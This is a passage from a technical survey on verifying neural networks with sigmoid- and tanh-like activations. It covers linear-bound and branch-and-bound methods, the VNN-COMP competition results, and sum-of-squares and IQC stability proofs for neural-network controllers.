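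The tangents give a better bound than the parallel lines because the worst case occurs at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, where the second neuron's pre-activation is −2, the end of its range. The tangent touches the curve there and introduces no error. The parallel line is 0.055 too low, which the weight of 7 turns into an error of 0.39. The tangents are much worse for the first neuron, whose pre-activation is 0, but its weight is only −1. Even plain interval propagation gives a slightly better bound than the parallel lines, at −0.05.

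The area around a single neuron predicts the bound for the network poorly, as it did for the algebraic band in the previous section's two-neuron example.

Measurements on trained image classifiers confirm this. Zhang and colleagues compared three published ways of choosing the lines on 20 networks with between 160 and 17,110 neurons. For each network they computed the average certified radius, the largest change per pixel for which the method could prove that the classification stays the same. VeriNet had the largest radius on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other seven, but their radii differed by at most about 3%. For example, the two radii were 0.0077 and 0.0076 on a network with three layers of 50 neurons trained on handwritten digits. The third method, RobustVerifier, had the smallest radius on all 20 networks.

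Zhang and colleagues therefore propose judging lines by their effect on the whole network. They define network-wise tightness by the certified radius, so a set of lines is tighter than another if it gives a larger radius. Finding the tightest set is a non-convex problem involving all neurons at once, so they solve it only in special cases. With one hidden layer, they search for the best lines by following the gradient. With several layers, they use tangents at the ends of each range, as in the example, and prove that this choice is optimal if no weight is negative.

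The condition on the weights makes sense because it ensures that the network's output never decreases when an input increases. The output is therefore lowest when all inputs are at their minimums and highest when all are at their maximums. In both cases every neuron is also at an end of its range, where the tangents are accurate. But interval propagation already gives the exact range of each output of such a network, so the tangents can only help with claims that compare two outputs, as in classification.

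Where the choice of tangents is provably optimal, the certified radius was up to 251% larger than with existing methods, and up to 122% larger on convolutional networks. For most trained networks, the choice is a heuristic because they have weights of both signs.

### Splitting the input range

No choice of lines makes the bound exact, but branch and bound can make the error as small as one likes. It splits a neuron's input range, then draws new lines and bounds the output separately for each part. It keeps splitting any part where the bound is too loose to prove the claim.

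For tanh with inputs between −2 and 2, the closest parallel lines that bound the function are 0.40 apart. Splitting the range at 0 reduces this to 0.28, and splitting it at −1, 0 and 1 reduces it to at most 0.08, slightly less than the height of the algebraic band. Splitting therefore shrinks the modelling gap, whereas raising the order of an SOS proof with fixed sectors does not. One could also recompute the sectors on each part, but each part would then need its own SDP.

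Splitting the ranges of 20 neurons in two can create over a million subproblems, one for each combination of halves, so branch and bound needs a careful choice of which neurons to split and where. The natural place to split a ReLU is its corner at zero, but a sigmoid has no corner. Until recently, most work on branch and bound dealt only with piecewise linear activations.

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extends branch-and-bound to sigmoid, tanh, sine and other smooth functions. Its method, GenBaB, computes good splitting points in advance and stores them in a table, so looking one up during verification takes almost no time. It also handles products of two variables, which occur in some recurrent networks and in vision transformers.

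GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN, came after Newton and Papachristodoulou's comparison, so they tested a version without this way of splitting sigmoids. It is an open question whether their SOS bounds would still be tighter than the current version's.

### Results of the verification competitions

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) tests such programs every year on the same problems and comparable hardware. Each problem consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. A program earns ten points for proving that the network meets the requirement or finding a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

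Eleven teams entered the next, larger round, and the results cover 13 programs and 3,618 problems in 30 sets, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). α,β-CROWN, which had also won in 2023 and 2024, came first. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second. It combines line-based bounds, zonotopes, integer programming and branch and bound. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes and handles sigmoids directly, came third.

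Judging by the developers' descriptions, none of the 13 programs uses SDP or SOS proofs. Nearly all rely on linear bounds or on sets such as zonotopes, usually combined with splitting. The organisers entered a deliberately simple program that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It came ninth, ahead of several more elaborate programs, though a program's total score also depends on how many problem sets it attempts.

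The competition is less informative about saturating activations. Ladner and colleagues list the network types for 25 problem sets. Four of the sets include sigmoids, always together with ReLU, and none includes tanh. One of the four concerns detecting shifts in the data a classifier receives. It has 72 problems, with an average time limit of five minutes each, and uses fully connected networks with 792 inputs and 342,000 to 855,000 parameters. Another concerns electrical power grids and combines sigmoids with trigonometric functions.

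Newton and Papachristodoulou's sigmoid network with ten layers of 50 neurons has about 23,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN ranked first overall, but the ranking adds up results from all the problem sets, most of which contain only piecewise linear activations, so it may not be the best for sigmoids.

The scoring also counts a program's claim to have proved a requirement as correct unless another program finds a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, reports a requirement as proved when extensive sampling finds no violation, a method its developer describes as unsound. Programs that do compute bounds often use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. An SOS proof at least produces an identity that others can check, although rounding affects that too.

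### The network sizes each approach has reached

The table lists the largest tests of each approach and the first reported size at which it failed or became too slow. The sizes are not strictly comparable, because the networks, computers and time limits differ.

| Approach | Largest reported test | First reported failure |
|---|---|---|
| Integer programming for ReLU | 2 hidden layers | no result for 3 layers |
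| DeepSDP | ReLU, 4 layers of 100 neurons | none reported |
| Sparse SOS, quadratic multipliers | tanh, 12 layers of 5 | sigmoid, 5 layers of 25 |
| Sparse SOS, constant multipliers | sigmoid, 10 layers of 50 | none reported |
| α,β-CROWN in the 2023 comparison | sigmoid, 5 layers of 25 | sigmoid, 100 layers of 1 |
| Two lines without splitting | sigmoid-like, 17,110 neurons | none reported |

The SDP and SOS figures come from an earlier stage of the field. They showed that semidefinite proofs can be much tighter than a single pass of linear bounds, which still holds for small networks. But the tests cover at most a few hundred neurons, while methods based on linear bounds were already handling trained classifiers with thousands in 2022 and have improved since. For checking an output limit on a sigmoid network of realistic size, a program that combines linear bounds with branch and bound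 is now the obvious first choice.

The number of neurons alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN failed on a network of only 100 sigmoids, but that network had 100 layers, while the largest classifiers in Zhang and colleagues' tests had at most eight.

### Has anyone compared an exact encoding with sectors?

No published study appears to have used both an exact algebraic encoding and sectors to bound the output of the same trained network with a saturating activation. Newton and Papachristodoulou use sectors for all their sigmoid and tanh networks and exact encodings only for ReLU. Fazlyab and colleagues test only ReLU. Zhang and colleagues compare different lines with one another.

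Wang and colleagues contrast an exact quadratic encoding with the slope constraint, but again for ReLU. In their experiments on robustness to input changes of limited Euclidean length, their bounds are on average 60% better than those of the benchmark method. The benchmark is a different method, so this improvement doesn't measure the benefit of an exact encoding over a slope constraint.

The outcome of such a comparison is hard to predict. In the two-neuron example, the exact encoding of the algebraic sigmoid did worse than a local sector for tanh at order 1 but gave the true value at order 2. In a larger network, the result would depend on which order the solver can handle and which redundant constraints are added to the exact equations.

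The clipped line would be a convenient activation for a first test because its exact encoding differs from range and sector constraints by one cubic equation. One could train one network, solve the SOS problem with and without that equation, and attribute any difference in the results to it. Including the equation requires order 2, and Newton and Papachristodoulou's method solved problems of that order for 40 ReLU neurons in under 12 minutes.

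## What have tests on closed-loop stability found?

In a control loop, any imprecision in how the neurons are described feeds back into the calculation at every step. The largest proofs discussed below cover 600 ReLU neurons using exact encodings and 64 tanh neurons using local sectors. No test applies both an exact encoding and sectors to the same saturating controller.

### What a Lyapunov proof requires

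Let the equilibrium be x = 0. Korda looks for a function V that satisfies two conditions along every trajectory:

V ≥ 0 and V⁺ − V ≤ −‖x‖²,

where V⁺ is the value one step later and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared state variables. Adding the second condition over steps 0 to N gives

‖x(0)‖² + ‖x(1)‖² + … + ‖x(N)‖² ≤ V at step 0.

The sum has the same upper bound for every N, so its terms tend to zero and the state converges. Korda's proof that trajectories starting near zero also stay near it requires V to be a continuous function of the state. V is continuous for ReLU and for the algebraic sigmoid, whose lifting variable √(c⁻² + x²) is continuous.

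Methods based on quadratic constraints usually take V = xᵀPx, where P is an unknown positive definite matrix. If zᵢ and yᵢ are the input and output of neuron i, measured from the equilibrium, Yin and colleagues require

V⁺ − V + Σ λᵢ(yᵢ − αᵢzᵢ)(βᵢzᵢ − yᵢ) ≤ −ε‖x‖²

for all values of the state and the neurons' outputs, with λᵢ ≥ 0 and some ε > 0. The real neurons make the sum nonnegative, so V has to fall. With a linear plant (the system being controlled), every term is quadratic, and the condition becomes a single matrix inequality in P and the λᵢ.

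An SOS search can use any polynomial constraints, polynomial multipliers and a V of higher degree. V can also depend on the neurons' outputs, so that a simple polynomial represents a function with different formulas in different regions. Take one ReLU neuron y = ReLU(x) in the loop

x⁺ = −0.3x − 1.7y.

Each step multiplies a positive state by −2 and a negative one by −0.3, so the state shrinks to 60% of its size every two steps. No function V = px² can prove this, because it quadruples after every positive state. But V = x² + 5y² works. It equals 6x² for positive states and x² for negative ones, so it falls from 6x² to 4x² in the first case and from x² to 0.54x² in the second. (Tripling V makes every drop at least x².)

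### Why a loose description costs more here

An inexact description of a neuron loosens an output bound, but it can make a stability proof impossible. Detailleur and colleagues explain that the Lyapunov function V must decrease along every trajectory the description allows, and an inexact description allows several next states for the same current state.

In the earlier example x⁺ = 1.2x − tanh(x), the global sector failed because it allowed the neuron to do nothing. It can also fail when doing nothing would be harmless. Consider

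x(k+1) = 0.6x(k) − 0.5x(k−1) − 1.2·tanh(x(k)).

If we replace tanh(x) by gx with any fixed g between 0 and 1, the state converges to zero. But the global sector also lets g change from step to step. If g alternates between 0 and 1, the state grows by about 14% every two steps. No V of any degree can decrease along that trajectory, so the global sector cannot prove stability however large the SDP is.

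The real system converges from every starting state, and an integral quadratic constraint (IQC) is enough to prove it. The off-by-one constraint limits how abruptly g can change. Give it a weight of 0.3 and the sector constraint a weight of 0.7. The standard frequency test for such constraints then comes down to

0.07 + 0.033c + 1.82c² − 0.6c³ > 0 for all c between −1 and 1,

where c is the cosine of the frequency, and this is true. With the sector alone the test requires 2c² > 0.11, which fails near c = 0.

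In such a proof, V may rise at individual steps because the IQC only limits a sum over time. The derivation of the off-by-one constraint used a function H that is never negative, and adding a suitable multiple of H to V gives a quantity that falls at every step. For tanh,

H = ln(cosh x) − ½tanh²x.

The IQC therefore brings in a Lyapunov function that no search over polynomials in x and tanh(x) contains.

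### Tests with local sectors and IQCs

Yin and colleagues tested their method on two controllers they had trained by reinforcement learning, each with two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons. The first balances the inverted pendulum described earlier, a mass of 0.15 kg on an arm of 0.5 m. They set all biases to zero during training, which puts the equilibrium at the origin. Local sectors were enough to certify an ellipse of starting angles and velocities, which the paper plots without giving its size.

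The second controller keeps a car in its lane at 28 metres per second. The four state variables are the distance from the lane edge, the heading error and the rates of change of both. The steering angle saturates at 30 degrees, and the actuator may add an error of up to 10%. Yin and colleagues assumed first-layer inputs between −0.6 and 0.6 and solved the problem with and without the off-by-one IQC.

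| | Local sectors only | With off-by-one IQC |
|---|---|---|
| det(P⁻¹) for the certified ellipsoid | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| Widest first-layer range with a proof | ±0.67 | ±1.4 |

The paper describes the determinant as proportional to the ellipsoid's volume, but the volume is proportional to the determinant's square root. The certified region is therefore about 1.9 times as large with the IQC, not 3.4 times.

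For the input bounds in the second row, tanh lies in the sector [0.87, 1] when inputs are up to 0.67 in size, and in the sector [0.63, 1] when they are up to 1.4. The IQC thus allows the proof to succeed with much looser sectors, but it requires a matrix P with 64 more rows.

### SOS proofs for nonlinear plants

Both of these tests use a linear model of the plant, with constraints to cover anything nonlinear or uncertain. In *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, Newton and Papachristodoulou instead keep the plant's polynomial terms exact. They also work in continuous time, which avoids discretization error.

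Their first test is a Duffing oscillator, a spring whose force contains a cubic term −z₁³, with a controller that has two layers of two ReLU neurons each. A quartic V and quadratic multipliers proved global asymptotic stability. When a sector constraint replaced the cubic term, stability could be proved only within a circle of radius 0.2. A discrete-time version was too large a problem for proving global stability. The oscillator is stable even without a controller, so the test mainly shows the benefit of describing the plant exactly.

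A harder test uses a system that has three state variables, includes products of states in its dynamics and is unstable without control. The controller has five layers of five tanh neurons, and its sector and slope constraints assume that each state variable lies between −3 and 3. A quadratic V gave a region of attraction close to the true region, which the researchers found by exhaustive search.

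The third test compares the method with quadratic-constraint methods. It uses the pendulum of Yin and colleagues, with torque limited to 1 newton metre, and a different controller that also has five layers of five tanh neurons. For angles up to 0.3 radians and angular velocities up to 1.4 radians per second, the SOS search found a quartic V. The region it certifies is clearly larger than those from a 2021 method by Pauli and others that uses Zames–Falb multipliers, although the paper shows this only in a plot. Neither Korda's method nor that of Yin and colleagues found a proof for this controller.

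This comparison favours SOS but not exact encodings, because the SOS proof also describes tanh by sector and slope bounds. The improvement probably comes instead from the quartic V, the polynomial multipliers and the treatment of gravity. Gravity is treated differently because the Zames–Falb regions are for a linearised pendulum, whereas the SOS proof accounts for the sine's remainder with a sector bound.

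### Hundreds of neurons with an exact encoding

Korda tested the exact ReLU encoding on random linear plants controlled by random networks, using a V that was quadratic in the state, the hidden neurons and the control input. He generated loops that were stable by construction, then changed coordinates at random so that the stability was no longer obvious from the matrices. The table shows the solver's time in seconds for networks with one hidden layer.

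| State variables | 10 neurons | 100 neurons | 200 neurons | 500 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 1.20 | 3.85 | 59.04 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 10.95 | 31.77 | not solved |
| 30 | 1.38 | 15.41 | 59.42 | not solved |
| 50 | 45.77 | not solved | not solved | not solved |

"Not solved" means that the modelling software needed more than two hours to set up the problem, so the solver never started. Korda expects that a custom program would greatly shorten this step. Depth was less of a problem, as a network of 30 layers took 16.2 seconds with ten state variables and 20 neurons per layer.

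The SDP produced a stability proof for every stable loop in these tests and for none of the unstable ones. Korda writes that his theory does not explain this success. Constructing the loops at random may favour ones with simple proofs. He presents the tests as a demonstration of computing speed rather than an evaluation on realistic controllers.

These times are possible because every polynomial has degree two, which keeps the multipliers constant. The lifted algebraic sigmoid would fit the same scheme with one more variable per neuron, but its order-1 SDP can be far looser than ReLU's, as the two-neuron example in the section on relaxation gaps shows.

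### Does every stable loop have a polynomial proof?

Korda cites stable polynomial systems in continuous time for which no polynomial Lyapunov function exists. Even for linear plants with ReLU networks, his undecidability theorem rules out computing in advance a degree at which it would be safe to stop searching for one.

He also proves a positive result, a converse theorem. Suppose that a twice continuously differentiable function W satisfies

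W ≥ ‖x‖² and W⁺ − W ≤ −‖x‖²

on the whole state space, and that the network's output changes at most in proportion to its input. Then on any closed and bounded set there is a polynomial V of the state alone that satisfies the same two inequalities.

The proof approximates W by a polynomial V with an error below ε‖x‖². If one step of the loop multiplies the distance from zero by at most L, the approximation changes the decrease per step by less than ε(1 + L²)‖x‖². V therefore still decreases at every step if ε < 1/(1 + L²), and multiplying V by a constant restores the original inequalities.

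The weak point is the requirement that W be smooth at the equilibrium. Korda could not show that exponential stability, meaning convergence at a geometric rate, guarantees a suitable W, and the loop x⁺ = −0.3x − 1.7·ReLU(x) is a counterexample. It converges exponentially, but near zero a twice differentiable W would have to behave like px², which quadruples after a positive state. The same argument excludes every polynomial in x. The proof above succeeded only because V also depended on the neuron's output.

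Smooth activations such as the algebraic sigmoid don't have this problem. If the loop is globally exponentially stable, one can take

W = 2(‖x(0)‖² + ‖x(1)‖² + … + ‖x(M−1)‖²),

where x(k) is the state k steps after starting from x. Over one step, W changes by 2‖x(M)‖² − 2‖x‖², which is at most −‖x‖² once M is large enough to make ‖x(M)‖² at most half of ‖x‖². Since each x(k) depends smoothly on x, so does W.

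Two gaps remain. A bounded controller cannot stabilise an exponentially unstable linear plant from every starting state, so for such plants no W exists on the whole state space. The theorem also guarantees only that V exists, and an SOS search may be unable to verify it, because Putinar's theorem needs a strict inequality everywhere and V does not decrease at the equilibrium.

### Certifying a limited region

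When only some starting states are safe, V has to fall only on a chosen set Q, but then the two basic conditions are no longer enough. Detailleur and colleagues give a neat counterexample. The system x⁺ = 2x is plainly unstable, yet on −½ ≤ x ≤ ½ the function

V = (x² − 4)²/5

is nonnegative and drops by 4.8x² − 3x⁴ at each step, which is more than x² for every nonzero x in that range. The function has its maximum at zero instead of its minimum, so it falls as the state moves away. The trajectory leaves Q before V can become negative, and the summing argument breaks down.

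Earlier methods avoided this by allowing only functions such as xᵀPx, which have their minimum at the equilibrium. Detailleur and colleagues found a larger family of functions that also have their minimum there and can include terms in the neurons' outputs.

They propose a second approach, in which the optimiser must prove that no trajectory leaves Q. V can then be any nonnegative polynomial in the state and the network's variables, and Q itself is the certified region. However, the problem now contains products of two unknowns, the shape of Q and the multipliers, so it is no longer convex. They start with a small ellipse from the linearised system and alternate between two kinds of SDP. One enlarges Q without changing its shape, and the other fixes some of the multipliers and changes the shape. Q never shrinks from one round to the next.

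### The two examples of October 2025

The first example is the mass on a spring mentioned earlier, whose damping force is an algebraic sigmoid. Its controller, built from two softplus substitutes, gives a smooth control input between −1 and 1 that matches a standard linear controller near the origin.

Detailleur and colleagues used time steps of 0.05 seconds and the backward Euler rule, in which the new state appears on both sides of the equation. A recurrent equilibrium network can express such an equation exactly. They then used a quartic V in position and velocity to prove that the loop is globally asymptotically stable.

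This is a genuine global proof for smooth saturating functions with no modelling gap. But global sectors would have been enough. Let q and v be the position and velocity after a step, and a the acceleration there. The sectors say that the damping force is δv with δ between 0 and 0.05, and that the control input is −g(0.0714q + 0.742v) with g between 0 and 1. Take the energy V = ½v² + ¼q². Over one step it drops by

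0.05·[δv² + g(0.0714qv + 0.742v²)] + 0.0025·[½a² + ¼v²].

The first term is negative only when v is small and has the opposite sign to q, and it is never less than −0.00009q². In that case |a| is at least 0.49|q|, so the second term is at least 0.0003q² and outweighs the first. V therefore decreases for every δ and g that the sectors allow, even if both change at every step.

The second term comes from the backward Euler rule, which adds a little artificial damping. This term disappears in continuous time, and the sectors then allow δ = g = 0, for which the mass oscillates forever. No proof is therefore possible from those sectors alone. The exact encoding excludes this case, so a continuous-time version would have been a better test of the encoding's value.

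In the second example, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of five neurons imitates a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem. The network was trained on 62,500 samples. Detailleur and colleagues then adjusted the output layer so that the origin was exactly an equilibrium, and added two ReLU neurons to clip the control input to between −1 and 1.

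The plant has two state variables, and the second follows x₂⁺ = 1.05x₂ + 0.1u. If x₂ reaches 2, even the strongest control input, u = −1, only keeps it there, so no controller can stabilise the plant from every starting state. The new method certified a region of attraction after seven rounds, when the solver reached the limits of its numerical accuracy. The region is smaller than the set of states from which the predictive controller can plan, but it includes some states outside that set.

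The proof, for 12 neurons and two state variables, used a sparse selection of degree-six polynomials and required much more computation per neuron than Korda's quadratic proofs. Neither example includes a tanh neuron or compares an exact encoding with sector constraints for the same controller.

### When the plant itself is uncertain

An exact encoding removes the error in the network's description, but errors remain in the plant model. The best way to handle them depends on what is unknown about the plant.

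Polynomials work well for an unknown constant. In *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, the pendulum's arm may have any length from 0.2 to 0.8 metres. Newton and Papachristodoulou treat δ = 1/length as another variable with the constraint

(5 − δ)(δ − 1.25) ≥ 0.

The pendulum's equations are polynomial in δ, so no further approximation is necessary. A quadratic V proved stability for all these lengths, but only for angles up to 0.1 radians and angular velocities up to 0.3 radians per second, a much smaller range of states than before.

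Disturbances also fit into Korda's SOS framework if polynomial inequalities bound them. For a disturbance w and a performance output p, Korda replaces the second Lyapunov condition by

V⁺ − V ≤ −‖p‖² + γ‖w‖²

and requires V to be zero at the start. Summing over time shows that the total of ‖p‖² is at most γ times the total of ‖w‖², and the SDP can minimise γ. He describes this extension without testing it.

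IQCs have a clear advantage when the unknown part has a memory. In the car example of Yin and colleagues, the actuator's error e is the output of an unknown linear system that receives the steering command u. The only information about it is that

Σ e(k)² ≤ 0.01 Σ u(k)², summed from the start to any later time.

The error at one moment may depend on the whole history of commands, so no polynomial relation between the current values of e and u can describe it. An IQC can capture exactly what is known about the error without a model of the actuator's internal workings. Time delays and neglected dynamics are similar cases.

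The plant and the neurons don't need the same kind of description. The stability theorem that Newton and Papachristodoulou use also accepts constraints on integrals over time, so one could combine an exact encoding of the network with an IQC for the actuator. They did not test this combination. With a 10% actuator error, it might help little on narrow ranges, where local sectors are already very accurate.

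Recent work with quadratic constraints has turned from checking finished controllers to designing controllers together with their proofs. Shah and Cortés (2025) did this for bilinear plants, in which the control input multiplies the state. Biazetto, Fiacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning with Safety and L^2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control*, consider a reaction–diffusion equation, which describes a quantity that grows as it spreads along a line, with a controller that acts only at one end.

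The state of this plant is a curve, equivalent to infinitely many variables called modes. All but finitely many modes die out on their own, so a tanh network only has to control the first few. But its control input also excites the neglected modes, which is called spillover. A proof for the truncated model alone would not account for this effect. Biazetto and colleagues use local sectors to derive matrix inequalities that guarantee stability for the full equation, with a chosen rate of decay.

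During training, the weights and the sectors change together, which makes the joint problem non-convex. To separate them, Biazetto and colleagues write each neuron's output as

y = ½(α + β)z + ½(β − α)ỹ,

the middle line of its sector plus a scaled deviation. The deviation ỹ always lies between −z and z, whatever the values of α and β. The optimiser can then adjust the transformed weights to imitate a predictive controller while enlarging the certified region of attraction.
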